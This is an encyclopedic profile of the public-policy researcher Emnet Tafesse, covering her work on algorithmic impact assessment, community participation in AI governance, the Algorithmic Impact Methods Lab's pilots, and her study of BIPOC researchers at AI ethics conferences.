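# Emnet Tafesse: career and research on algorithmic impact assessment, participation and red-teaming

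## Education, posts and published work

Emnet Tafesse is a public-policy researcher who studies how people affected by artificial intelligence can take part in assessing and governing it. She did most of her published work in the AI on the Ground program at Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute in New York. By June 2026 the institute listed her as an affiliate working as community program manager at a coalition of technology researchers. She is the lead author of one long report, on who feels welcome at AI ethics conferences, and co-authored or curated several other works.

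Much of this work concerns algorithmic impact assessment, a process for identifying how an algorithmic system could affect people and places, ideally before it is deployed. An algorithmic system is software that makes or shapes decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. Similarly, before closing a street to cars, a city might ask shopkeepers, bus drivers and wheelchair users how the closure would affect them, while the plan is still easy to change.

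Red-teaming means having a designated group look for weaknesses in a plan, organization or system as an adversary or critic would. For example, testers red-team a chatbot by trying to get it to give dangerous instructions.

Tafesse and her colleagues also use the word "sociotechnical" to mean that a system's behavior depends on technology, people, organizations and setting together. For example, if a hospital alarm sounds so often that tired nurses mute it, patients are in danger even though an engineer testing the alarm on a bench would find nothing wrong with it.

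### Education and early work

Tafesse earned a bachelor's degree in political science at Howard University, then a master's in public policy, with a certificate in global conflict studies, at the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy. Her current Data & Society staff biography, *Emnet Tafesse*, lists these degrees without years, and an older Data & Society biography with the same title adds a minor in sociology. Before joining Data & Society, she was a project associate at the University of Chicago's Urban Labs, where she worked on criminal justice reform and education projects.

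Tafesse describes how she came to the field in the introduction to *Blooming in Muddy Waters*, a 2023 conference report she wrote with Young and colleagues. She recalls daily slights against her and her BIPOC (Black, Indigenous and people of color) peers, and a public-policy curriculum that ignored systemic problems. She also saw others overlook the expertise of BIPOC students and professors. She and her peers responded by founding their own student organizations.

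Tafesse's first academic conference was Data for Black Lives, which she dates to 2018. The technologist and activist Yeshimabeit Milner founded it, and Tafesse remembers it as "a breath of fresh air" after graduate school. She learned there how data and research can harm Black communities and how researchers and activists might use the same tools against oppression, and she made lasting friends. She credits that event and later ones, some far less welcoming, with giving her a "personal mission" to understand the spaces that BIPOC communities make for themselves.

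Tafesse wrote this recollection about five years later to introduce a study of conferences, so she picked out the experiences that led to that study. The recollection explains her choice of subject well. But it leaves out Howard, Urban Labs and how Data & Society came to hire her, which makes it a poor guide to the order of her career.

### Data & Society and after

No source gives the date Tafesse joined Data & Society. She was there by March 2022, when a preprint gave the institute as her affiliation, and probably by the previous autumn, since the institute's older biography lists a resource from November 2021 among her work. Her first title was research analyst, which the institute still used when describing her October 2023 conference report.

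That report came out of a grant for research on diversity, equity and inclusion, which Tafesse held in its first year. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a leading academic meeting on the social effects of algorithms, created the grant in 2022. Tafesse attended three AI ethics and machine learning conferences that year, then returned to FAccT in 2023, in Chicago, where she presented findings from a draft at a workshop.

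Her title had changed by June 2025, when *Chatbots in Disguise* (Singh, Garofalo and colleagues, 2025) described her as one of four researchers on a Data & Society team interviewing people about mental health chatbots. She therefore moved from staff researcher to affiliate between June 2025 and June 2026.

Her newer employer is the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (CITR), which Data & Society's biography calls the "Coalition for Independent Tech Researchers". It launched in October 2022, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Fellow Brandi Geurkink Joins the Coalition for Independent Technology Research*, and brings together academics, journalists, civil society researchers and community scientists. It had more than 300 individual members and 50 research groups when it chose Geurkink as its first executive director, to start in January 2024. CITR works to protect the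 right to study technology's effects on society, partly through the courts. In May 2026 it publicized a case, *CITR v. Rubio*, in defense of researchers facing visa denials and deportation. A month later it announced that members had intervened in a European case over researchers' access to data.

The coalition also runs community projects of the kind that Tafesse's job title suggests. *Participatory AI Research Network* (2026), a July post by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, describes one such project, a series of monthly meetings for people who involve the public in gathering evidence about technology. More than a hundred people had written in after reading a paper on public involvement in the science of AI. The subject is close to her own research, but the post is signed "CITR Team" and does not mention her, so crediting the network to her would be a guess.

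Older biographies of Tafesse are still online and can mislead. One version of her Data & Society page lists her as a research analyst, and her Tech Policy Press contributor page lists her as a current researcher with AI on the Ground.

### Her link to the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab

Data & Society launched the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab (AIMLab) in May 2023 to develop and pilot ways of assessing algorithmic systems together with the communities they affect. The lab grew out of earlier research at the institute, and its director is the media scholar Tamara Kneese (*Tamara Kneese*, Places Journal).

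Tafesse's biographies all place her in AI on the Ground, where she was already working when AIMLab began, and none lists her as a member of the lab. Data & Society includes a September 2024 lab post, *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab: Methods from the Field*, among the "related resources" on her staff page. This is weak evidence of authorship, because the same list includes a November 2024 discussion of AI's environmental harms at New York University's Institute for Public Knowledge, and the event description names four speakers, none of whom is Tafesse.

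Data & Society's page *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* offers a toolkit and accounts of the lab's pilot assessments, crediting them to the lab as a whole rather than to named staff. It traces the lab's approach to two 2021 studies, *Assembling Accountability* and *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss, Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Ranjit Singh and Madeleine Clare Elish wrote both, and Tafesse did not co-write either.

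Tafesse's one firm connection to AIMLab is *Participation versus Scale*, a 2024 article she co-wrote, which the lab lists among its recent publications. Four of her co-authors also worked on the 2021 studies. She therefore contributed to the research around AIMLab, but there is no evidence that she worked on its pilots or toolkit.

### Collaborators and credits

Singh, a Data & Society researcher, co-wrote all five works below that have a full author list including Tafesse. Metcalf, also at Data & Society, is the first author of two papers on accountability and co-wrote two of the other works. According to the author note to Meg Young's *Participatory AI? Begin with the Most Affected People*, Young uses participatory methods to study how to make surveillance and AI answerable to the public. Briana Vecchione was one of the four researchers on the chatbot interviews.

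The accountability papers are two versions of one project. In *A relationship and not a thing*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) argued that accountability exists between developers, regulators and the public, and is not a feature of software. That preprint lists the fourth of its five authors as "Emnet Tafese", with one "s". This is almost certainly a misspelling, because the affiliation is Data & Society and the reworked version, which Metcalf, Moss and colleagues published as *Taking Algorithms to Courts* at FAccT in June 2023, lists the same five people in the same order with her surname spelled as usual.

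The preprint marks Metcalf, Moss and Singh as equal contributors, which suggests that Tafesse had a smaller part, though her exact share is unknown. Her share is also unknown in *Participation versus scale* (Young, Ehsan and colleagues, 2024), where she is fourth of seven authors. The article, published in the online journal *First Monday*, is about the mismatch between local public involvement and AI products that companies run worldwide.

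*Blooming in Muddy Waters* is much clearer about who did what. Tafesse conducted every interview, made the field observations, designed and distributed the survey, and led the first round of analysis. She and Young created the codebook, the set of categories the team used to sort the interview material. They also produced the outline and were mainly responsible for finishing the draft. Singh and Metcalf helped identify themes and contributed writing, revisions and citations. Of the works covered here, this is the most reliable guide to Tafesse's own views, and she wrote most of it in the first person.

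Tafesse and Abigail Oppong worked with AI on the Ground to curate *Democratizing AI for the Global Majority*, a series of contributions from researchers in Africa, Asia, South America and the Caribbean. The arguments in the individual pieces are the contributors' own.

Tafesse's earliest listed works are two December 2021 posts on *Points*, Data & Society's blog, and the November 2021 resource. They are the hardest to identify because the institute's older biography of her doesn't give their titles. The resource may be Data & Society's *Recommendations for incorporating human rights into AI impact assessments* (2021), a pair of papers with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. The month and publisher match, but nothing else links the papers to her.

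| Date | Work | Named collaborators | Tafesse's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Untitled Data & Society resource | None listed | Listed in her older biography |
| December 2021 | Two untitled posts on *Points* | None listed | Listed in her older biography |
| March 2022 | *A relationship and not a thing*, preprint | Metcalf, Moss, Singh, Watkins | Fourth of five authors, as "Tafese" |
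| June 2023 | *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, conference paper | Metcalf, Moss, Singh, Watkins | Fourth of five authors |
| October 2023 | *Blooming in Muddy Waters*, report | Young, Singh, Metcalf | Lead author; did all primary research |
| April 2024 | *Participation versus scale*, journal article | Young, Upol Ehsan, Singh, Michele Gilman, Christina Harrington, Metcalf | Fourth of seven authors |
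| September 2024 | *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab: Methods from the Field*, blog post | None listed | Listed on her staff page |
| February 2025 | *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, report | None listed | Listed on her staff page |
| June 2025 | *Chatbots in Disguise*, blog post | Singh, Livia Garofalo, Vecchione | Last of four authors |
| Undated, 2024 or later | *Democratizing AI for the Global Majority*, series | Oppong | Co-curator |

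## Algorithmic accountability and impact assessment

### Accountability as a relationship

In the 2022 preprint *A relationship and not a thing*, Metcalf and colleagues argue that accountability is a relationship, although the phrase "algorithmic accountability" can suggest that an algorithm itself is accountable. In their view, publishing a description of how a system works does not make its developer accountable to the people it affects if they have no formal way to demand changes to it.

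"Taking Algorithms to Courts" uses two terms from Mark Bovens, a scholar of accountability. An "actor" has to explain and justify its conduct to a "forum", which can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. With algorithms, the actor is whoever develops or operates the system, and the forum is usually a regulator. The paper adds the public as a third party, meaning people who come together because a system affects them in similar ways. It does so because regulators often rely on companies to test their own products, and such regulators tend over time to adopt the companies' view of what matters. The public can counter this, mainly by going to court. Courts can compensate injured people and make regulators answer for careless oversight.

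Publishing documents does not create this relationship. The developer has to write most of the documentation, so it chooses which effects to record, and trade secrecy protects much of the rest. Liability law also gives companies a reason not to look for dangers, because a company that knows about a danger and does nothing is easier to sue than one that never checked. The paper compares this with tobacco companies, which knew smoking was dangerous, hid it and paid for skewed research. Even if a developer wrote everything down, a harmed person would still need somewhere to take the documents.

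In the United States, a federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has "standing". The plaintiff must show a legally recognized injury that is linked to the defendant's conduct and that a court order could remedy. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, the Supreme Court required the injury to be "concrete and particularized" and "actual or imminent". Under rulings from 2013 and 2016, neither fear of harm nor a bare procedural violation is enough. Algorithmic harms fit these tests badly because many of them slightly worsen the odds for a very large number of people.

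German journalists tested hiring software that scores video interviews and found that adding a bookcase to the background, or changing the tint of the picture, significantly changed a candidate's scores. An applicant rejected after a low score may see only the rejection. If she does not know that software scored her, she has no reason to ask for documents. If she does find out, she has to prove that the product was flawed and that the flaw led to her rejection. For that she needs the model, its training data and its accuracy figures, all of which the vendor holds. Discrimination law helps her only if she can show bias by race, sex or another protected category, so it does not cover bias based simply on whether she has a bookcase behind her.

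Something similar happened in *Newman v. Google*, where Black video creators claimed that YouTube had restricted their videos because of race. As evidence, they cited a complaint by Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, about the company's "biased filtering and blocking tools". The court rejected this evidence because it could not tell whether YouTube used the same tools as Google. Google could have clarified this but had no obligation to.

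Detroit police arrested Robert Williams by mistake after a facial recognition error, and in 2021 he sued for compensation and for changes in how the police use the technology. He could sue only because the police had arrested him personally, and people who merely faced a higher risk of false arrest because of biased training data could not sue over that risk.

Metcalf and colleagues look to environmental law for a way around this. Under a 1969 US statute, developers of many large projects must study the environmental effects before they can get a permit. Opponents who think the study missed something sue the agency that accepted it, because standing is easier to establish than in a suit against the developer. Under a similar rule for algorithms, the vendor of the interview software would file an assessment with an agency, which would publish parts of it. Job seekers could then challenge the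 agency for accepting an assessment that never checked whether a candidate's furniture affects the score. They would have to show that the agency's decision affected them, but not that a bookcase was the reason one of them missed out on a particular job.

To support this, the authors propose a public right to read assessment documents, including those that describe a system's purpose, its limits and the criteria its developer used to measure fairness. They also want regulators to give researchers access to assessments and work with the standards bodies that decide how developers measure their systems.

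The paper's proposed remedy may run into the same problem with standing that it is meant to get around. It relies on new procedural rights, and the Supreme Court has held that a bare breach of procedure does not give a plaintiff standing. The paper cites a legal scholar who thinks these precedents limit the new rights that legislators can create, but it does not explain how its proposal would survive them. The remedy also needs an agency with the power to approve or reject systems, so it is more a plan for legislation than a strategy that an injured person could use now.

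### Participation and scale

A public of this kind has to form before it can make demands, and companies that sell one product worldwide cannot easily hear from it. In *Participation versus scale*, Young and colleagues find three tensions between participatory methods and commercial AI.

One tension is about where development happens, since companies make decisions centrally while participatory projects spread them across many places. Another is about who counts as the public. Companies work with groups they can calculate from data, such as users under 25 in Brazil. But tenants who organize against a face-recognition lock on their building have defined themselves as a group, and no customer database would list them as one. The last tension is about why to ask for public input. Companies tend to want it because it improves the product, whereas the participatory tradition holds that people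 should have a say in what affects them even if the product gets no better.

Young and colleagues think investment can ease these tensions. They measure scale by the infrastructure needed to extend a system into new settings, as well as by the system's size. Companies have spent heavily on the infrastructure that lets commercial AI spread, and Young and colleagues want comparable spending on the practical side of participation. They cite case studies in which such investment supported public involvement in designing or governing AI. These cases were chosen to show that this is possible, so they are a poor guide to how often it works or what it would cost a large company.

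Money also does less to resolve the disagreement over purpose, since a company could pay for many workshops and still keep every decision to itself. Data & Society (2023) acknowledged this danger in an October essay on public participation, citing researchers who warn of "participation washing", in which consultation makes harmful conditions look acceptable. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024) adds that participatory methods usually start from a specific application and the people it affects, a starting point that general-purpose models lack.

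In her own essay on participatory AI, Young appeals instead to the developers' interests, arguing that affected people can make technology more valuable by directing it toward real problems. This may well persuade a product manager, but it would give the company no reason to listen to residents who want the product removed.

### How the lab works

The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, whose pilot reports do not name Tafesse, tried this kind of participation on real systems. The lab adapts participatory action research, in which researchers follow a community's lead in identifying problems, work with it on solutions and help it gain decision-making power. It brings community advocates together with technical auditors, social scientists and technology workers to discuss a system that an organization is building or considering.

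Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024) distinguishes algorithmic impact assessments from algorithmic audits. Audits grew out of checks on how well a system performs, although many now cover more. Impact assessments are more closely tied to regulation and extend beyond the system to its surroundings. For example, an auditor might test whether a camera recognizes a parked van, while an assessor would ask what happens to a person sleeping in the van after the camera recognizes it.

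The lab does not certify systems as safe, because no one can foresee all of a system's consequences. It says its researchers are not consultants. They treat partners as research sites, and before agreeing to work with one, they use a template to discuss its risks, its priorities and who would hold the power.

By September 2024 the lab had begun to call its work "impact engagement", because the pilots had taken months of building trust with organizations and communities, and "assessment" suggested a single finished report. Residents also wanted something for themselves. In one city they asked for workshops on how AI is used, and didn't want only to evaluate a system for the city. The new name reflects the view that a workshop or two is not enough. But success in engagement is harder to judge than whether an assessment changed a product, because a relationship can seem to be going well while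 the product stays the same.

### The San José cameras

In July 2023, San José's city council told staff to find out whether object detection, software that picks out particular things in images, could help enforce the city's 72-hour parking limit. The city then mounted cameras on municipal vehicles and collected footage from December 2023 to July 2024, mostly in one council district. Four vendors took part.

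The cameras scanned for potholes, blocked bike lanes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people might be living in. The journalist Todd Feathers reported this on the front page of *The Guardian* while the lab's assessment was still under way. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) recounts that the city's privacy office had expected concerns about this and was already working with the lab to hear from community organizations.

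Most of the residents who raised concerns in that process worked for immigrant rights. The city contacted organizations representing homeless people. Young and Kneese do not say how many people took part or whether any of them lived in a vehicle, though people living in vehicles had the most to lose.

Many residents had concerns that a more accurate camera would not have resolved. They feared that the city would use the system to punish people living in vehicles and encampments instead of helping them find housing. They wanted to know whether its purpose was enforcement, public safety or connecting people to services. They also asked whether the city was doing enough about the high rents and long waits for shelter that were pushing people into vehicles.

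The protocol on San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* page bars city staff from using the data to identify individuals or investigate immigration status, and requires them to delete footage or blur faces and license plates within a month. But it lets police request stored footage, so a promise that officers are not watching live would not have reassured everyone. The protocol, as updated in April 2024, lists parking violations and abandoned vehicles as permitted uses but does not list tents or lived-in vehicles.

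Young and Kneese write that after the article, the city shifted its focus from detecting encampments and lived-in vehicles to road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment. They give the newspaper most of the credit for the change, which is easier to believe because they ran the assessment and had reason to credit it instead. But the residents did help determine the new focus.

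Other explanations are possible. *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (US Department of Transportation, 2025) attributes the removal of encampment detection to limited capacity and privacy concerns. The software also performed poorly at some of these tasks. It found potholes with 97 percent accuracy but lived-in vehicles with only 12.5 percent, and it could not reliably enforce the parking limit because it lost track of vehicles that had moved slightly. The department lists encampments and graffiti as the categories the city removed and does not mention lived-in vehicles, so its summary supports only part of Young and Kneese's account.

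Encampments can still appear in the footage after they are taken off the list. The trash detector was 88 percent accurate, and the department notes concerns that it could misidentify encampments. If it mistook a tent someone lives in for debris, the city might send a cleanup crew.

The program has continued. Thorpe (2025), in *San José reports 97 percent pothole detection in AI pilot*, describes a $260,000 grant from the Toyota Mobility Foundation. In February 2025, the city held community meetings on a second phase. Lizzette Arias of US Ignite, an organization supporting the pilot, reports that residents were asked which objects the software should detect. In Data-Smart City Solutions' *Fellowship Field Notes*, undated but from 2025 or later, Ala'a Kolkaila, a fellow in the mayor's office, says that object detection and plans for citywide engagement are still being developed. Residents at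 one event asked for help with uneven sidewalks, blocked bike lanes and overgrown plants. Kolkaila also worries that the city's complaint records miss people who do not know how to complain. Public meetings can miss these people too.

### Two chatbots

Between November 2023 and February 2024, the lab worked with the Mozilla Foundation and Kwanele, a South African nonprofit now called Gender Rights in Tech. Kwanele had built Zuzi, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, to help survivors of gender-based violence get legal help and protection orders. According to Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Case Report*, 27 people took part in the assessment, including six survivors, eight social workers and service providers, and two police officers.

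The lab ran two workshops of two hours each. In one, participants wrote scenarios about "T", a fictional survivor who turns to the chatbot, and worked out what she might ask and what could go wrong. This let survivors draw on their experience without having to tell their own stories. In the other, they tried Zuzi and wrote their own test prompts.

Participants pointed out that an abuser might check a survivor's phone, and that advice to talk to someone you trust is condescending to a person who has nobody. One felt the bot's probing questions resembled a police interrogation. Others liked the bot, and one compared it to "an older sister with legal knowledge". Some doubted a chatbot belonged in this work at all, but Kwanele mainly wanted feedback that would improve the model. It promised improvements, including better referral information and more culturally sensitive definitions of abuse,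 but made no formal changes during the assessment. The workshops were in English, and the lab did not consult children or rural survivors outside Kwanele's network, so the most isolated users had little say.

For the wellness pilot, the lab partnered with a company owned by a private equity firm. The company's chatbot, Zenith, offered tarot readings, astrology and relationship advice. Data & Society's *Pilot 3 Case Report* (2025) describes how 28 undergraduates at a San Francisco university tested the chatbot's personas for the lab. The students worried about privacy, emotional dependence and how the chatbot would respond if someone mentioned self-harm. Yet they often felt more comfortable confiding in it than in a stranger, which makes the privacy concern more pressing.

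The company treated the exercise as free user testing, but Zenith's product manager found the lab's documentation useful as "leverage in internal discussions". Although students had warned about dependence, the company kept refining the personas and planned to let users unlock new ones to keep them coming back. Nobody consulted the psychics on the company's other platforms, whose work Zenith might replace if it succeeded.

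### The toolkit

After 18 months of pilots, the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab turned its method into a toolkit of scripts, slides, consent forms and report templates for organizations without large technical teams. Staff first run a 90-minute introduction to AI, so that residents can discuss the system on more equal terms, and then hold an hour's discussion of it. The session plan allots ten minutes to first reactions and fifteen each to hopes, concerns and expectations, including who should have access to the data and for how long.

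The lab's web version is also for technology companies and nonprofits, and community groups can adapt it to evaluate a system themselves. Data & Society produced the May 2026 edition, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit*, with the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies. The toolkit is mainly for city staff and covers six stages, from defining the problem to responding to a crisis. It advises staff to start as early as possible and to budget for interpreters, childcare, gift cards for participants and payments to community organizations. These expenses, which are easy to cut from a tight budget, are small examples of the infrastructure that *Participation versus scale* calls for.

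The method collects questions and likely harms before a system launches, but it does not measure how much the system changes people's lives. A city that follows every step could still be wrong about which harms will occur, so it would also need a technical test. In San José, the city could not have got the 12.5 percent figure for lived-in vehicles from an hour of discussion, or learned from the accuracy test what residents feared it would do with a correct match.

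### The lab's own doubts

The lab has asked whether its presence reduces harm or "rubber stamps" harmful systems. Refusing to certify systems only partly protects against this, because a company can still advertise that it consulted the community without claiming that anyone approved the product. But some partners told the lab that its involvement had let them slow a project down or say no. These are the partners' own accounts, and the Zenith case is a reason for caution, because the manager who valued the lab's findings there could not get the company to act on them.

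The researchers also had no final say and often had little control over the process. One partner's product changed dramatically twenty minutes before the first workshop. Elsewhere, the staff they were working with lost their jobs, and what those staff had learned about the community could easily be lost.

Data & Society's summary of the pilots warns that assessments may become symbolic unless news coverage, policy or a prior commitment pushes organizations to act. The 2022 preprint helps explain why. Each pilot had an actor and at least some members of an affected public, but none had a forum that could order changes. *The Guardian* partly served that role in San José by making inaction embarrassing. Kwanele and the wellness company faced no comparable pressure, and neither made a major change in response to its pilot.

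Young and Kneese recommend that assessors report directly to senior leaders, hold some sessions in public and work with journalists. City staff told them that an earlier, public assessment could have answered some of the concerns in the article. But Young and Kneese recognize that organizations may not open their systems to researchers who might brief the press. Newspapers also will not give every system front-page coverage, so a legal duty would be more dependable. The lab notes that many jurisdictions now require assessments before deployment. Such a law might do little for the applicant with the bookcase, however, unless it also required someone to respond to the findings.

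## Who takes part in AI ethics and research

### The conference study

FAccT, where "Taking Algorithms to Courts" appeared, is one of a few conferences where researchers work out which harms of AI to study and how to measure them. In *Blooming in Muddy Waters*, Tafesse and colleagues ask how BIPOC researchers fare at these events. Such researchers did much of the field's founding work. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, for example, showed that facial recognition's accuracy varies with race and gender. But BIPOC researchers are underrepresented at the conferences, and many of those Tafesse met felt out of place.

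Tafesse attended three conferences in 2022: FAccT in Seoul, the Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in Oxford, and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) in New Orleans. FAccT and AIES deal only with AI ethics. NeurIPS is a much larger machine learning conference, and one interviewee said people in the field can hardly avoid it because they present work, find collaborators and meet recruiters there.

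Over a year of research, Tafesse interviewed 16 attendees and organizers, observed sessions and ran an online survey. She recruited people through emails, Twitter posts and fliers at the conferences. The survey drew 102 responses, but only 53 people finished it. Nearly half of the respondents were graduate students, and 39 percent identified as Black.

FAccT, one of the three conferences studied, funded the work with a grant from a surplus left over from the previous year's online-only conference. Tafesse and her co-authors state that FAccT had no privileged access to the data. They also report criticism of FAccT, quoting an interviewee who had experienced more racism there than at any other conference and found it especially infuriating from people who write about fairness.

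Tafesse did all the fieldwork herself. She writes that her identity as a Black, first-generation Ethiopian-American woman shaped the connections she made and helped her get frank answers from other BIPOC scholars. An outsider would probably have heard less. But her reputation may also have drawn people with bad experiences to her, as she suggests when describing her return to FAccT in 2023.

### Tokenization and assumed identity

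Tafesse found two main problems at all three conferences. One was tokenization, or treating one member of a minority group as a stand-in for the whole group while the institution changes little else. A survey respondent complained of people who treat a single person as the representative of "all BIPOC everywhere".

The other problem is that colleagues assume from a researcher's race that she belongs to a community AI has harmed, or that she is an expert on race, whatever she works on. At one panel, the moderator asked the BIPOC panelists only about race. An attendee told Tafesse that they would have answered, "I'm not an intersectionality expert." Intersectionality is the study of how race, gender and other identities combine to shape how people are treated. The attendee wanted moderators to respect it as a discipline with its own specialists, and felt that the questions devalued the work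 of the women on the panel.

Either problem can occur without the other. If the members of a committee keep asking their one Black colleague what Black researchers want, they are tokenizing him, even if none of them assumes AI has harmed him. If several Black researchers present posters on chip design and visitors ask each of them what it is like to be misidentified by a police camera, none of the researchers is a token, but the visitors are still making assumptions about their lives based on their race.

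Tafesse thinks experience matters in research. She draws on standpoint theory, the view that people's position in society can let them see things others miss. But a colleague cannot tell from someone's race alone which experiences she has had, or whether she wants to build her research on them.

Most diversity efforts at the conferences aimed to bring in more BIPOC attendees. Tafesse supports this, but argues that higher attendance alone would solve neither problem and might make both worse. She does not explain how, but presumably if a conference invites more people for the sake of diversity and keeps the same moderators and habits, more people will be treated as representatives. One interviewee at NeurIPS said that travel grants were not enough and that white attendees also had to change their mindset. But higher attendance could also help, since it is harder to treat someone as a token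 when she is not the only BIPOC person in the room. The study did not compare conferences by attendance, so it does not show which effect is stronger.

### What conferences could change

Tafesse and her co-authors make recommendations in five areas, starting with the range of disciplines and professions. FAccT had grown from six subject tracks in 2018 to ten in 2023, only four of them in computer science. Even so, respondents said that reviewers measured papers against Western research and rejected critical work that did not fit. Tafesse and her co-authors want the senior reviewers who oversee each subject area to learn to spot papers rejected for their geography or culture instead of their quality. Some organizers worried that computer scientists would stop coming if the program became too broad.

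Affinity groups such as Black in AI and Queer in AI hold their own workshops and social events, and some pay for members to travel. One interviewee described the main NeurIPS conference as "like 95% white men" and the Black in AI workshop as home. But NeurIPS held these workshops the day before the main program, so few other attendees saw the research presented there. Tafesse and colleagues recommend spreading the groups' events across the main conference days, which would also let someone who is both Black and queer attend both groups' events. A larger audience would help members' careers, though it could make the events less of a refuge. Tafesse and colleagues recommend advertising only the public events to everyone, so the groups could still meet privately.

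Several attendees said that keynotes by the computer scientists Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Rediet Abebe had made them feel welcome at AIES. Others noticed that the people running AIES were still mostly white. But inviting more BIPOC organizers would add to the unpaid work that many conferences already ask of the same scholars. Training moderators and session chairs, another proposal, would burden these scholars less. It would also directly address the panel problem and a complaint from several survey respondents that moderators took questions only from white men.

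Travel grants often work by reimbursement, so a student may have to spend hundreds or thousands of dollars and wait months to be repaid. Tafesse and her co-authors propose paying the money in advance. One NeurIPS interviewee questioned the value of travel grants altogether, saying that they had presented a paper and would now fly home, where nothing would change. They would rather have had funding for a language-technology lab for students in their own country.

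The last area is location. Seoul was FAccT's first venue outside the United States and Europe, and moving the conference helps people who cannot get American or European visas. But local scholars can end up doing unpaid event planning, such as finding venues and translating contracts, for a program that remains largely about Western concerns. The report recommends hiring a professional planner and waiving fees for everyone who lives within two hours' travel.

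These are a few of the report's roughly fifty proposals, which are not ranked or costed. Training moderators is cheap, but paying every grant holder in advance would require available cash. Tafesse admits that she is asking a lot of volunteers who hold their posts only temporarily, and a short list of priorities would have been easier for them to use.

### How much the study can show

The survey was voluntary, and people with strong feelings about the subject had the most reason to respond. The report quotes many comments but does not count how many respondents had each kind of experience. The study also did not survey white attendees for comparison, so it cannot show which complaints are common to newcomers in general. It is also slightly unclear how many different people are quoted, because nearly the same sentence, about seeing few people "that look like me", is attributed once to an interview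 from March 2023 and once to a survey respondent that April.

The study covers only race and ethnicity, and Tafesse and her co-authors leave caste, gender, disability and migration to other researchers. They acknowledge that "BIPOC" groups together very different people. Only 2 percent of survey respondents identified as Hispanic or Latinx, so the study provides little evidence about them in particular. It provides good evidence that tokenization happens and what it feels like, but not how common it is.

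The best numerical comparison is *Are AI ethics conferences different and more diverse* (Acuna and Liang, 2021), which studied authorship at AI ethics and traditional computer science conferences. White authors were more common at the ethics conferences, and Black researchers were represented about as they were in computer science. Tafesse and her co-authors cite the paper for a milder claim, that the two kinds of conference had similar racial and ethnic diversity. The original finding would have supported their case more strongly. Their interviews add evidence of how a moderator treated researchers, which a count of authors cannot show.

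When FAccT met in Chicago in June 2023, Tafesse saw many more advocates, policy workers and community members than before, and the organizers had involved local groups such as the Invisible Institute. She links this progress to her study. The study may have contributed, since one of her co-authors co-chaired the conference track meant for such participants, but its influence is hard to separate from that co-author's work or from FAccT's earlier plans to broaden its program. The conference had also announced that it would meet in Latin America in 2024.

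She called the same event arguably "the most visibly inclusive FAccT ever", but BIPOC attendees told her some of the worst stories of exclusion she had heard, which supports her doubts about attendance. FAccT also had no money that year for another study like hers.

### Interviewees who posed as chatbot users

At the conferences, people assumed that Tafesse's interviewees had experiences they might never have had. In a later project, some interviewees claimed such experiences themselves. Singh and colleagues describe the project in *Chatbots in Disguise*. The four researchers wanted to learn how people in the United States used chatbots for their mental health, and they paid participants for their time. From the first interviews, the answers were fluent but oddly vague. One interviewee said he used chatbots for emotional support "all the time" but could explain only that he used them for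 his mental health. Some interviewees never turned on their cameras, and others gave an American location that did not match the time of day visible on screen.

The researchers began asking the same question in several ways. Nearly 25 minutes into one interview, they told a man that they would pay him either way and asked him to be honest. He admitted that he hardly used chatbots for mental health and explained how people prepare for such interviews. They read the recruitment notice, tell ChatGPT to act like the kind of person the researchers want, and have it produce likely questions and answers. Some rehearse the answers, and others read them out word for word during the video call.

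Singh and his co-authors were more fascinated than angry. They see the practice partly as a survival strategy, because a research interview pays much better than most online gig work. That is plausible, but the post relies on one man's account and gives no figure for how many interviews were affected. Whatever the motive, the practice damages the research, because a team that believed these answers would have learned what ChatGPT predicts a chatbot user would say.

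Some researchers create such stand-ins on purpose. For *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024), Kapania, Agnew and colleagues asked 19 qualitative researchers to repeat interviews from their own studies with a language model playing the participant. At first the researchers were surprised by how closely its stories matched those they had heard from people, but after several more questions they found that the answers lacked substance and context. Kapania and her co-authors use the term "surrogate effect" for the way such simulations displace the people they imitate. Unlike these researchers, the Data & Society team had to work out that they were questioning a model, but persistent follow-up questions exposed the weakness in both cases.

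The confession also raised a problem of consent. The man had agreed to talk about mental health and ended up describing how he and others mislead researchers. Singh and his co-authors ask whether an interviewer should then stop and seek consent again. They quote him at length without naming him, but do not say whether they sought his consent again. They also ask whether faked interviews could be evidence about gig work, and whether that subject needs its own study. Such interviews could be useful only if researchers know which ones are fake.

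Stricter screening would catch some impostors but could also put off genuine participants. Someone who confides in a chatbot at night, for example, may have good reasons to keep the camera off while talking about it.

### Dependence on imported AI

In the series *Democratizing AI for the Global Majority*, Tafesse and Oppong ask whose knowledge shapes AI across whole regions. Data & Society included the series in its November 2025 collection, *AI in the Majority World*. "Global Majority" and "Majority World" are alternatives to "Global South" and refer to the regions where most people live.

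In their curators' introduction, Tafesse and Oppong argue that wealthy northern countries build most AI systems, and that these systems carry their makers' assumptions abroad. Countries that come to rely on them may then have little control over tools that do not suit their cultures or economies. For example, a health ministry might build its clinics around a foreign diagnostic tool that handles a local language badly. If the vendor saw no profit in fixing this, the ministry would have to put up with it or start again. Tafesse and Oppong want communities to develop their own methods and resources, as well as to reject imported ones. They argue in general terms and leave the experiences of particular countries to the contributors.

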